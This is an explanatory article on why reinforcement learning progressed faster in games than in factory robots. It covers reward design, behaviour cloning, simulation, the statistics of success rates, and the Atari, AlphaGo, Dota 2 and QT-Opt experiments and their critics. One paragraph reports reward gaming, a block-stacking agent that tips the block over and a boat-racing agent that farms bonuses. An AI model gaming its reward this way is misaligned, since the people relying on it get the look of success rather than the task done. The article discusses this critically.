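# Reinforcement learning in industry and robotics: why research ran ahead of deployment, and the routes into working robots

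## Learning by trial, learning by imitation, and what counts as deployment

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward based on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. RL became famous in the 2010s, when programs trained with it beat expert players at board games and video games. Industry adopted it more slowly. Most factory robots still replay motions that an engineer programmed, and many of the newer robots that do learn first learned by copying people.

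Claims about RL in robotics are hard to compare, partly because people use the same words for different things. A "deployed" robot may have worked a single shift, and a success rate that is excellent in a laboratory can be too low for a production line.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

Suppose a robot arm has to move loose metal parts, one at a time, from a bin onto a conveyor belt. *KinetIQ Ascend*, a 2026 account by the London robot maker Humanoid of its RL work, describes a real case in which a robot picks steel bearing rings out of a bin and sets them on a conveyor to feed a machine.

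In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a survey of RL on real robots, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) define the problem in terms of states, actions and a reward function. The state is the full situation at one moment, including the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the position of every part in the bin, and the weight and slipperiness of the part in the gripper. Cameras and sensors capture only some of this, and researchers call that partial view an observation. An action is the next command to the arm, which can be as fine as a motor command for each joint or as coarse as "pick the part on the left". The fine level is often unavailable on industrial arms. In *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of simulated test problems modelled on real applications, the part-picking arm learns at the level of planned trajectories because users cannot modify the manufacturers' joint controllers.

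The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns each observation into the next action. Training consists of adjusting this function.

The reward is a number the robot receives after each action. A simple reward is 1 when a part comes to rest on the belt and 0 otherwise. Such a sparse reward is easy to specify but hard to learn from, because an untrained arm may move around for hours before a part lands on the belt by chance. A dense reward adds smaller rewards for intermediate progress, such as bringing the gripper closer to a part. This speeds up learning, but a poorly designed dense reward teaches the wrong behavior. If the arm gets points for every lift and none for placing, the best policy is to pick up the same part again and again.

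RL algorithms maximise the return, which is the discounted sum of all the rewards in an attempt:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the arm takes ten actions a second and γ is 0.99. A part that reaches the belt after five seconds adds 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, to the return. A part that takes ten seconds adds about 0.37, and a part that falls on the floor adds nothing, so even this simple reward favours policies that succeed quickly. The return varies between attempts because the parts never lie in quite the same way, so the goal is to maximise its average. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot-learning library, writes this average as J(π) = E[Σ γᵗrₜ], where π is the policy and E is the expected value.

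During training the arm makes many attempts with small random variations. The algorithm compares the return of each attempt with what the policy usually achieves, and shifts the policy towards the actions that led to better results. When a single reward comes at the end of fifty actions, it is hard to work out which ones mattered, which is one reason RL needs so many attempts. On a physical arm each attempt takes time, wears the machine and may require a person to refill the bin.

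### Copying a person, or programming the arm

Behaviour cloning (BC) uses no reward. A person guides the arm through the task many times by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands. A neural network then learns to output the person's command for each image, by the same supervised method that trains an image classifier on labelled photographs. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) describes this as the simplest way to use demonstrations. *LeRobot* points out that BC is attractive in practice because nobody has to design a reward and exploratory movements pose less risk to the arm.

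The drawback is that the training signal doesn't show whether the part reached the belt. Training pushes the network to match the person, including any hesitations and fumbles. Humanoid reports that after RL its bearing-ring robot worked at 1.5 times the speed of the human demonstrations it had learned from, and that RL raised throughput, the number of tasks completed successfully per hour, by 42%. The robot had learned first by imitation and then by RL, a combination that the 2019 review already called common.

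Most factories use neither method. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, all at the Korean robot maker Neuromeka) describes the usual procedure, known in the trade as "teaching". An engineer specifies a fixed sequence of positions and adds commands such as closing the gripper, and the robot replays the sequence with little feedback from its surroundings. This is reliable as long as every part arrives in the same place.

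Factories add machine vision to robots that pick loose parts from a bin. *Picking Bins Empty* (Töper, Yelvande and colleagues, 2026), a study by Mercedes-Benz and German research institutes, describes such a system. Software detects a part, fits the part's digital design model to the camera data to estimate its position and orientation, and looks up gripping points that an expert has usually set by hand. The arm then uses the best grip it can reach without a collision. A worker has to step in when the detector misses a part, the position estimate is off, or a part lies in a corner where the arm can't reach any of the stored grips. On three car parts, the conventional system had a bin clearance rate of 50.9%. A version that fell back on a neural network to propose new grips, and kept a tally of which grips held, reached 100%. The tally is a very limited form of learning by trial and error,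 because the system ranks individual grips by their record and does not train a policy over a sequence of actions.

Programmed control is still hard to match for precision. According to *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark for robots under industrial constraints, rule-driven control achieves repeatability of less than a millimetre in calibrated set-ups, without training data. The paper cites errors of centimetres by generalist learned policies in some precision-placement tests. These policies include vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The comparison somewhat favours programmed control, because calibration removes much of the variation that learned policies are meant to handle.

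### What a simulator supplies

A simulator is a program that computes what the arm, the parts and the belt would do. Given the current state and an action, it applies the physics of motion and contact over a very short time step and returns the next state, along with artificial camera images and sensor readings. This removes most of the time and labor of trial and error, because a computer can simulate thousands of arms at once and reset the bin after every attempt. It can also check automatically whether a part is on the belt, since the program stores the exact position of every object.

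*RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a bin-to-conveyor task of this kind. A simulated arm with two depth cameras, force sensors and a magnetic gripper has to move every U-shaped metal part from a bin to a belt as fast as possible. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, write the controller, so no policy has to be trained. The benchmark then scores the controller under conditions the agents have not seen. Simulators are thus useful for testing as well as training.

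Simulated physics is only approximate. Tang and colleagues consider an exact replica of the real world usually impossible, and Töper and colleagues say the contact between gripper and parts in a cluttered bin is especially hard to reproduce. Because of these differences, which researchers call the sim-to-real gap, a policy that does well in simulation may do worse on the real arm. One common remedy, domain randomisation, varies friction, weights, lighting and other conditions from one simulated attempt to the next. A policy that works across the whole range is more likely to work with the real values.

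### Demonstrations, pilots, paid work and products

In this field, "demonstration" can mean either a recorded example for behaviour cloning or a display of what a robot can do. In the second sense, the developer chooses the task and the objects, and staff may reset the scene by hand between attempts. Such a demonstration shows that something is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would work elsewhere.

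A pilot puts the robot in a real workplace for a limited time, usually with agreed targets. Companies tend to blur the line between pilots and deployments. Siemens reports that Humanoid's wheeled robot moved 60 totes (plastic containers) an hour in Siemens logistics operations, ran for more than eight hours and succeeded in over 90% of its pick-and-place attempts. On those figures it was a pilot, though Siemens states that the robot "was deployed" and The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) also calls the event a deployment.

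Some announcements come even before the trials. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes an agreement between a warehouse operator and a robot maker to begin expanded trials in 2027. Up to 1,000 robots would follow over four years, but only if the machines meet agreed targets for productivity and safety.

In a paid deployment, a customer pays for robots to do regular work. Agility Robotics (2026) announced such a contract for its humanoid robot Digit with Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm in February 2026. According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Toyota Canada signs humanoid robot deal with Agility*, the contract followed a year-long pilot and covers seven robots, due on the production line that April. The contract is good evidence that Toyota finds Digit useful, but it is no evidence for RL, because Agility did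 not say in its announcement how it trained the robot.

Spot, the four-legged inspection robot, is the clearest example of the reverse case, a commercial product in which RL trained one component. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the right foot with reinforcement learning* explains that Spot's earlier controller computed dozens of candidate stepping plans in under a millisecond and chose among them with a scoring system that engineers found hard to change safely. The company then trained a policy in over a million simulations to handle the part of the walking strategy that was hard to program, and kept the existing model-based controller for what it already did well. The policy ran for thousands of hours in simulation and on test robots before customers received it in a software update. Customers therefore rely on RL whenever Spot walks, although RL accounts for only part of the walking. Tang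 and colleagues reserve the top level of their six-level scale of real-world success for commercial products of this sort.

RL can contribute to a deployed robot directly or indirectly. The use is direct when RL set the parameters of the policy that runs on the machine. Spot qualifies, and so would a bin-picking policy that first learned by imitation and then improved by trial and error. The use is indirect when RL shaped an earlier stage of development. With walking robots, developers often use RL to train a "teacher" policy in a simulator, where it has perfect knowledge of the terrain, and then train a "student" policy to imitate the teacher using only realistic sensor data. The student may never have received a reward, but without RL it would have had no teacher to imitate. Counting only direct use therefore understates RL's influence, but counting every indirect use would be too broad,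 because many language models that now write robot code were also trained partly with RL.

### What a success rate is worth

Humanoid notes that a robot at a workstation repeats its task thousands of times a day. Suppose the bin-picking arm completes 3,000 cycles a day, or about one every 29 seconds around the clock.

| Success rate | Failures in 3,000 cycles | Chance that 20 steps in a row succeed | Flawless trials needed to show the rate (95% confidence) |
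|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 12% | 29 |
| 98% | 60 | 67% | 149 |
| 99% | 30 | 82% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 98% | 2,995 |

At a 98% success rate, the arm fails every 24 minutes on average, and somebody has to stay close by. At 99.9%, the target that The Robot Report (2026) gives for Humanoid's RL programme, one worker could look after many arms. Improvements that look modest in percentages can therefore decide whether a robot is worth having. Humanoid reports that success at picking items from a cluttered tote rose from 80% to 98%, which at 3,000 cycles a day would cut failures from 600 to 60. The severity of a failure matters too, since a part that slips back into the bin delays work by a few seconds, while a jam can stop the line.

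The roboticist Rodney Brooks says that a robot technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after the first laboratory demonstrations to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten for each additional nine of reliability. This is a rule of thumb from a long career, not a measurement, but it gives a sense of how much work can remain after a convincing video.

Long tasks fail more often than short ones when each step is equally reliable. If a job has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To complete the whole job 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts. Kim and colleagues ran a robot on Neuromeka's own motor production line for 5 hours and 10 minutes, using programmed motions together with learned controllers, some of them trained by imitation. It made 108 motors,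 and 322 of its 324 cable insertions and solderings succeeded, a rate of 99.4%. Each motor needs three of these operations, so if the two failures fell on different motors, the success rate per motor was 98%. To recover from small errors, the arm drew the cable back a few millimetres and tried again when a sensor registered too much force. Adding retries like this is often an easier way to make a robot reliable than perfecting its first attempt.

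Proving a high success rate takes many trials. Suppose an arm succeeds in 30 trials out of 30. An arm with a true success rate of 90.5% would do that about one time in 20, so at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. In general, after n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as roughly 3/n at the same confidence. Showing a 99.9% success rate therefore takes about 3,000 flawless trials, a full day of the arm's work. An arm that succeeds exactly 99.9% of the time would pass that test only about one time in 20. It would need a true rate near 99.99% to have a three-in-four chance of passing.

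In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) use a slightly stricter bound. With 20 successes in 20 trials, their lower bound on the success rate is only 83.2%. They also warn that robot trials may not be independent. Thirty attempts on one afternoon, with the same lighting and batch of parts, may provide less evidence than the formula implies.

Laboratory studies rarely come near such numbers, and for many research purposes they don't need to. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) used 30 trials per task, with manual resets. Its method succeeded in 25 of the 30 gear-assembly trials, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 93%. That is enough to distinguish it from a rival method that succeeded in 11 of 30, but far too little to predict its performance over a day in a factory. Distinguishing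 policies with closer success rates takes many more trials. Gao and colleagues estimate that telling a 60% policy from a 70% one takes about 356 trials of each. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, estimates that about 100 real trials are enough to measure a single success rate to within ten percentage points either way. It also describes how to compare policies with fewer trials by scoring how far each attempt got instead of only whether it succeeded, which in one case cut the number needed from 80 to 18.

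A percentage alone doesn't show any of this, so *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends that researchers also state the number of trials. In its example, two policies for a pancake task succeeded in 15 of 18 trials (83.3%) and 11 of 17 trials (64.7%), too few to be confident that the first policy is really better.

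## The landmark experiments of 2013 to 2019 and the checks on them

Between 2013 and 2019, RL programs went from playing simple video games to beating top professionals at Go and the world champions at Dota 2, a video game for teams of five. The programs' developers hoped the same methods would soon help with products, science and medicine. Other researchers, including some who worked on RL every day, tested the methods and found that they often failed outside favourable conditions.

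### Atari: learning from the screen and the score

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) the picture, the controls and the score, which is roughly what a human player has. Its input was the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and its reward was the change in score. The researchers counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 so that the same training settings would work for all seven games.

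For each possible action, a DQN estimates a value Q, the return to expect from taking that action now and playing as well as possible afterwards. Perfect estimates would satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the current situation, a the action, r the immediate reward, and s′ and a′ the next situation and action. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow. At first the network's estimates don't fit the equation, and each training update shrinks the mismatch. The program made all its moves at random at first, and one in ten at random after a million frames, so that it would keep finding new possibilities. It also learned from random samples of its last million frames, because consecutive frames are too similar for it to learn much from them.

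Training took 10 million frames per game, or at least 46 hours of play at 60 frames a second. The DQN averaged 168 points at Breakout, against 31 for an expert human after about two hours of practice, and it beat the human at Pong and Enduro. At Seaquest it averaged 1,705 points to the human's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attributed the weak results to the long-term strategy those games need.

A 2015 version learned 49 games and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level in over half of them. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) expected the technology to "help us build more useful products", such as a Google app that could plan a backpacking trip through Europe on request. They also hoped it would lead to discoveries in climate science, physics, medicine and genomics.

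An early check suggested that the deep network was less essential than it seemed. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) identified the assumptions about screen images in the DQN's design and built them into a much simpler linear method, which achieved scores competitive with the DQN's. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, a few Atari games remained difficult for years, but by 2020 a program that used a higher-level controller to guide its learning had succeeded at 57 games.

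### Go and chess: learning from self-play

Go has far too many positions for a program to search them all. Silver and Hassabis (2016) explained in *AlphaGo* how DeepMind's program narrowed the search. The company first trained a policy network by imitation on 30 million moves from human games, until the network predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. The network then improved by RL, playing thousands of games against other versions of itself. A second network learned to estimate the likely winner from any position. During a match, the program used both networks to decide which continuations to explore. A decade later, Humanoid also used imitation first and then RL to train its bearing-ring robot.

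AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Robohub's *No more playing games* (2017) reports AlphaGo's later wins over two of the world's best players, 4–1 against Lee Sedol and 3–0 against Ke Jie.

DeepMind then dropped the human games altogether. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced, started from random play and knew only the rules. Its reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusted the network to reduce this quantity:

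l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

In this formula, z is the result of the game, v is the network's prediction of that result, p is the network's own move probabilities, and π is the move probabilities after the program has searched ahead. Reducing (z − v)² makes the predictions more accurate. Reducing −π·log p brings p closer to π, so the network learns to assign high probabilities, without searching, to the moves that a search would rate highly. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, small.

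DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate AlphaZero's training games. AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, and in a 100-game match it won 28 games and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its judgement of positions made up for a much smaller search. But the search relied on knowing exactly which position each move would produce, and no one can predict with that precision how a pile of metal parts will shift when a gripper pulls one out.

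Silver and Hassabis hoped in 2016 that such methods would help with problems "from climate modelling to complex disease analysis". By the end of that year, DeepMind (2016) saw "the first early signs of real-world impact" in its work on Google's data centres. Ten years after the Lee Sedol match, Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, linked AlphaGo to advances in protein structure, mathematics and the discovery of algorithms, but listed no results with robots. The mathematical work is the most similar to AlphaGo. It shares an advantage with board games, because a computer can check a formal proof exactly and start a new attempt very easily.

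### Dota 2: scale, and a changing game

Dota 2 resembles the physical world more than Go does. Players see only part of the map, a match lasts about 45 minutes, and the program has to choose among thousands of possible actions at each of some 20,000 steps. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained its program, OpenAI Five, almost entirely by scaling up existing methods. The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. Winning alone was too rare a signal, so the team added rewards for events such as collecting resources and found them important for successful training.

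The program trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, mostly by playing against its latest version. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, losing to 29 teams. Its win rate includes 3,140 wins from games that opponents abandoned, and would be 99.0% without them.

OpenAI also made the task easier by limiting the program to playing with or against 17 of the game's 117 characters, using hand-written rules to choose its purchases, and giving it the state of the game as data so that it didn't have to interpret the screen. But the game's publisher kept changing the rules, and changing conditions are a common problem in factories too. Retraining from scratch each time would have been too expensive, so the researchers developed ways to transfer the old network's skills into a modified one, which they did more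 than twenty times. The last change of game version came eight days before the match with OG. Each transfer took engineering work, and a production line that often changes its parts would need similar work.

Berner and colleagues expected long time horizons and incomplete information to become "increasingly central to more capable AI systems". OpenAI had already used the same training platform to teach a robot hand to manipulate objects.

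### QT-Opt: half a million grasps on real robots

The most direct test for industry was Google's *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018), in which seven robot arms practised picking objects out of bins. The arms made 580,000 grasp attempts in about 800 robot hours over four months. The reward was 1 if the gripper held an object above a certain height at the end of an attempt, minus 0.05 for each time step to encourage speed. The robot then dropped the object back into the bin, and a computer compared camera images to check whether the grasp had succeeded.

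QT-Opt uses the same kind of Q estimates as the Atari program. But an arm can move in infinitely many ways, so QT-Opt can't compare every action. Instead it samples 64 candidates, finds the six with the highest estimated values and samples 64 more near those six. The early training data came from a hand-written program, which succeeded in 15% to 30% of its attempts and controlled the arms until the learned policy reached 50%.

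After another 28,000 grasps with the latest policy, the robots succeeded in 96% of 714 test attempts on objects they had never handled. An earlier self-supervised method, trained on 900,000 grasps, reached 78%. The policy also learned to push objects apart and adjust a slipping grip, which nobody had programmed it to do.

The test with 714 attempts was easier than most factory work, because the robot could pick any object and each one went back into the bin. In a harder test, repeated five times, one robot had 30 attempts to empty a bin of 28 objects. It succeeded in 88% of the first 20 attempts but only 76% of all 30, and it cleared the bin in two of the five runs. The last objects were often small and stuck in corners, where the conventional system in the Mercedes-Benz study also had trouble.

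At 3,000 cycles a day, a single arm would need more than six months to make 580,000 attempts. At a 96% success rate, it would then miss 120 grasps a day. Most misses would take only a few seconds to retry, so the rate could be good enough for sorting mixed goods. Misses would matter more if the arm were feeding a machine that needs a part every few seconds.

### The conditions that a factory lacks

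In all four projects, practice was easy to repeat, and restarts and scoring were automatic. A factory robot that picks parts from a bin and sets them on a conveyor usually has none of these advantages unless someone builds them.

| | Where it practised | How a new attempt began | How the computer knew the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari program | A copy of the console in software | Restart the game | The game's own points |
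| AlphaZero | A computer with the exact rules | Set up the board in memory | Win, draw or loss |
| OpenAI Five | The real game, on many machines | Start another match | Match result and game events |
| QT-Opt | Seven physical arms | Drop the object back into the bin | Camera images before and after the drop |
| Factory arm that learns on the line | The production line | A worker refills the bin | A sensor or vision system that someone must install |

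*Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, a 2018 essay in The Gradient by the Stanford graduate student Andrey Kurenkov, calls Go perhaps "the hardest easy problem". Its rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a computer can simulate and score a game with little computation. Go is hard only because players have so many options at each move. Kurenkov accepts that Dota 2 is much harder, but points out that it is still easy to simulate and that OpenAI's program didn't need vision or have to control a body.

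Ibarz, Tan and colleagues at Google wrote in *How to train your robot with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) that much deep RL research used video games and simulated control, and so avoided the constraints of learning in real environments. Unlike a video game, a real environment gives the robot no ready-made score. If the robot learns from camera images, its reward may have to come from those images too. Engineers then need to build a vision system by hand, which partly defeats the purpose of learning from images.

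### What Siemens expected in 2018

Industrial engineers followed these experiments with interest, but some were more cautious than the AI companies. Solowjow and Aparicio (2018) described the German manufacturer Siemens's view of RL in *Reinforcement learning shows promise for industrial robotics*. They thought that RL could help with contact and friction, which are hard to describe in equations, and with decisions such as which part to pick. But they noted that Google's bin-picking robots had needed months of training and that learning everything from sensor input to movement had worked poorly for precise tasks. They wrote that the "current hype" had "a valid motivation", but that RL was not the main ingredient of success. They compared it to the chocolate in a chocolate cake, with conventional control methods as the eggs and flour.

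Their own robots combined the two. A standard controller moved the arm into position, and RL added a correction to handle friction and contact. Roboticists now call this kind of learned correction a residual policy. One robot learned to place a gear wheel on a shaft in fewer than seven attempts, compared with hundreds of thousands for QT-Opt. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the Siemens robot handled one known part and started with a controller that could already do most of the task. But many factory tasks offer the same advantages. Solowjow and Aparicio warned that even seven attempts could damage parts, and suggested that conventional control should filter the learned commands.

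Both Siemens engineers and academic critics cited Boston Dynamics as proof of how well robots could work without RL. That was true in 2018, but Spot now walks using a mix of RL and model-based control. This supports Siemens' approach of combining RL with conventional control more than it supports replacing conventional control.

### Irpan's case against deep RL

The best-known criticism came from Alex Irpan, who worked on RL for robots at Google and co-wrote the QT-Opt study. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, February 2018), he wrote that when people asked whether RL could solve their problem, he usually told them it couldn't, and that he thought this answer was "right at least 70% of the time." The figure was a rough personal estimate. His argument was about deep RL, meaning RL with large neural networks, and he expected the method to improve.

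An improved Atari program from 2017 needed 18 million frames, about 83 hours of play, to reach a human-level median score across 57 games. People learn most of these games in minutes. Irpan found that other methods often did better when a good model of the task was available. For example, a search program that could try out moves in the Atari emulator easily outscored the DQN. He called that comparison unfair because the DQN didn't search, but the unfairness may not matter to a customer who wants a working system.

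Robots have become faster learners since then. Ibarz and colleagues reported in 2021 that physical robots could learn to open a door or stack Lego blocks in two to four hours, though they worked in controlled laboratories and could generally handle only the objects they had trained with. Learning a varied task from scratch on a physical robot still takes a long time. The companies that used RL by 2026 mostly avoided doing so, for example by using simulation at Boston Dynamics and imitation at Humanoid. Irpan had listed RL as a final refinement step among his hopes for the future.

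RL maximises the reward as written, even if the designer meant something else. In one experiment, a simulated robot was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. It earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it learned to tip the block over. In a boat-racing game, the program collected bonus items instead of finishing the race, because the bonuses were worth more. A sparse reward, given only when the task is completed, avoids such mistakes but is harder to learn from.

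This criticism still applies because, although simulators measure positions exactly, somebody has to decide what to measure and how to weigh speed against damage. Learning a reward from people's preferences has become routine for language models, whose answers people can compare quickly. It is harder to judge from a video which of a robot arm's two grips on a part is better, because the video doesn't show the force on the part.

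**Local optima.** A policy can settle on a poor method and never discover a better one. A simulated two-legged runner learned to flip onto its back and push itself along from there. Irpan guessed that it first learned that falling forward was better than standing still, then that a flip earned slightly more, and by then was too far from normal running to discover it by small changes. He knew of no exploration method that worked everywhere.

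Demonstrations help a great deal here because the policy starts close to a method that works. In the bin-picking case, this largely removes the problem of getting a first success. The policy may still not find the best method, particularly if the robot's gripper allows a technique that no human demonstrator would think of.

**Narrow learning.** Irpan also described agents that played laser tag well against the opponent they had trained with but badly against one from another training run. Domain randomisation and larger collections of demonstrations have since made policies more robust. But both work best for variation developers anticipated, and in 2026 *LIBERO-Industry* still cited placement errors of centimetres by generalist policies.

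Training can be unstable even on one of the simplest test problems, balancing a simulated pendulum. Irpan trained a program to do this ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices, and three of the runs failed. He had previously spent six weeks reproducing a published algorithm, which he had expected to take two or three. The delay was partly because correct code also fails on many runs, so he couldn't tell from a failed run whether his code had a bug.

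Irpan then looked for practical uses of deep RL and found only two that convinced him, both at Google. He listed what the successes in games had in common: almost unlimited practice, a simplified version of the problem, a clear reward and often the chance to learn by self-play. These conditions explain fairly well why RL succeeded at Go before it did in factories.

### Random seeds, code and simple rivals

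Several studies measured how much this instability affected published research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018), one of the most influential, found, according to Irpan's summary, that two implementations of the same algorithm could perform differently with identical settings, and that multiplying all rewards by a constant could change the results significantly. Even five training runs, a common number in papers at the time, might not be enough to compare two methods. A researcher could make identical methods look clearly different by choosing the runs carefully.

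Small numbers of runs can hide how often a method fails. If 30% of runs fail, as in Irpan's pendulum test, about a third of research teams that tried the method three times would see no failures (0.7³ ≈ 34%).

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) asked whether the standard tests needed deep RL. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, they used linear policies, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of sensor readings. The program changed the weights slightly in random directions, ran the simulated robot with each change, and moved the weights towards the changes that had earned more reward. Their main result, quoted in The Gradient, was that this method matched the sample efficiency of the best existing methods on a popular set of simulated walking tasks. A high score on those tasks was therefore weak evidence for the value of deep networks. The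 finding does not carry over directly to bin picking, where the policy has to interpret camera images and a weighted sum of pixels would be of little use.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) re-analysed scores on several benchmarks, including Atari games with limited practice. They found that papers often drew conclusions from average scores over a handful of runs without showing the uncertainty. Some apparent differences between algorithms became much less clear once they accounted for it. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results so that a few extreme runs have less influence.

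Better statistical methods are available, but robot studies in 2026 still struggle to collect enough data for them. Their results vary by chance both between training runs and between trials on the robot. Thirty trials of one trained policy give some idea of how good that policy is, but little evidence of whether the same training would work again. Gao and colleagues' estimate of how many trials a comparison needs leaves out the variation between training runs.

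A company can tolerate unstable training more easily than a scientist can because, as Irpan noted, it can train several versions and use the best. This adds to the cost and requires careful testing. If a company picks the best of ten policies after 20 trials each, the winner's score is probably due partly to luck, so the company should test that policy again before relying on the score.

### Tessler's reply

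Two years after Irpan's essay, Tessler argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan listed. Newer algorithms needed less data, could learn from recorded experience and could infer a reward from people's preferences. For Tessler, deep RL "works" if training reliably finds good solutions to complex problems, instead of succeeding with some random seeds and failing with others. He thought the major difficulties were over by that standard.

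The reply is strongest on training in simulation, where many computers can run practice in parallel. Tessler's own examples show that algorithms still needed a good deal of tuning. In one simulated task, an algorithm known for failing completely became competitive with the best methods after small changes to its settings. The best discount factor, γ, also varied by task. The usual value of 0.99 makes an algorithm plan roughly 1/(1 − γ), or 100, steps ahead. That was best for a simulated hopping robot but too short for a swimming one. Such tuning is practical in simulation, but on a physical arm each new setting would require another round of practice.

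Irpan and Tessler therefore disagreed less than their titles suggest. Irpan was mostly concerned with whether a newcomer could apply RL to a new problem, and Tessler with whether specialists could get consistent results on established ones. Spot's controller and Humanoid's results support Tessler's optimism about specialists, but they don't show that an ordinary factory could do the same without a specialist team.

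### Nine challenges in one bin-picking cell

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gave a more systematic list of difficulties, naming nine that standard benchmarks mostly left out. All nine can arise in moving parts from a bin to a conveyor.

| Challenge | In the bin-picking cell | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from existing records | Logs from the old programmed robot contain few alternative grips | Eased where good demonstrations exist |
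| Learning from few real attempts | Practice uses up production time | Eased by simulation and imitation |
| Many inputs and possible actions | The arm gets camera images and can move in countless ways | Largely solved for inputs, less so for precise movement |
| Safety limits | The arm must not hit a worker or the bin, even while learning | Still depends on conventional safeguards |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Lower parts are out of sight and gripper pads wear down | Eased by varied training |
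| Several goals at once | Faster picking may scratch more parts | Open |
| Explanations for operators | A technician wants to know why the arm caused a jam | Open |
| Fast decisions | The next command is due within a tenth of a second | Solved for small policies, harder for large ones |
| Delays | A badly placed part may cause a jam only a minute later | Eased if the developers know the delay and train for it |

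In a follow-up study, Dulac-Arnold and a larger group built a test suite that added delays, sensor noise, changing physics and other such difficulties to simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making robots walk. They introduced the difficulties first separately and then together. Two algorithms that did well on the original tasks performed much worse when several difficulties occurred at once, as they usually do in a factory, even at the easiest of three levels. Because the tests were simulations with artificial faults, they show how sensitive the algorithms were but can't be used to predict a failure rate on a real production line.

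Neuromeka's motor line shows how engineers handle several of these challenges without a general solution to safe exploration. Programmed motions did the routine work, so the learned controllers had to deal with fewer situations.

### What the benchmarks rewarded

Researchers used games and simulated robots because everyone could run the same test and get a clear score. But benchmarks also influence what people work on. Tessler complained that reviewers favoured record scores and complicated new algorithms, although simpler methods often worked better and were easier for others to adopt. Irpan similarly distinguished a good solution from a good research contribution. For example, an engineer who solves a bin-picking problem with a standard controller may have nothing to publish.

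Irpan also repeated a joke that RL was the only area of machine learning where it was acceptable to train on the test set. An Atari program was scored on the same game it had practised on. This is reasonable if the game is all that matters, but a robot will encounter parts, lighting and faults that it has not practised with. QT-Opt was a useful exception because it tested robots on objects that were not used in training.

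In *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?*, Mannor blamed the choice of problems. Mannor thought a usable system should explain its decisions, adapt to new conditions and recognise when it is performing badly. Engineers should also be able to test and replace its parts over its lifetime, and it should improve with more data and computing power. Research on Go and Dota 2 had advanced only the last of these, and Mannor concluded that solving such games "does not bring us much closer" to RL systems that work in the real world. That looks too harsh in hindsight, at least for Dota 2, because robot developers later made wide use of PPO and large-scale training in simulation.

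The usual scores also left out most of the costs that decide whether a robot is worth buying. A program that needed a thousand times more practice could still rank first, and the weeks experts had spent tuning it did not count against it. Solowjow and Aparicio wanted a shared test for industrial assembly, hoping it would do for robots what the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs had done for image recognition. Siemens had published a gear-assembly task in 2017, with parts that any laboratory could print.

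Newer benchmarks such as *Gym4ReaL* and *RLE-Bench* are closer to industrial work, but both run in simulation, so their scores don't account for broken parts or the hours a worker spends refilling the bin.

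## What theory says about imitation and trial and error

Behaviour cloning and RL are both inefficient on their own, for different reasons. Behaviour cloning learns only from situations the demonstrator encountered, so a robot may need many demonstrations, or continued help from a person, before it can handle its own mistakes. RL lets the robot learn from those mistakes, but if the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an untrained robot may never reach it. Theorists have worked out how bad both problems can get and under what assumptions, and their results largely explain why developers start with imitation and then add RL.

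### What behaviour cloning minimises
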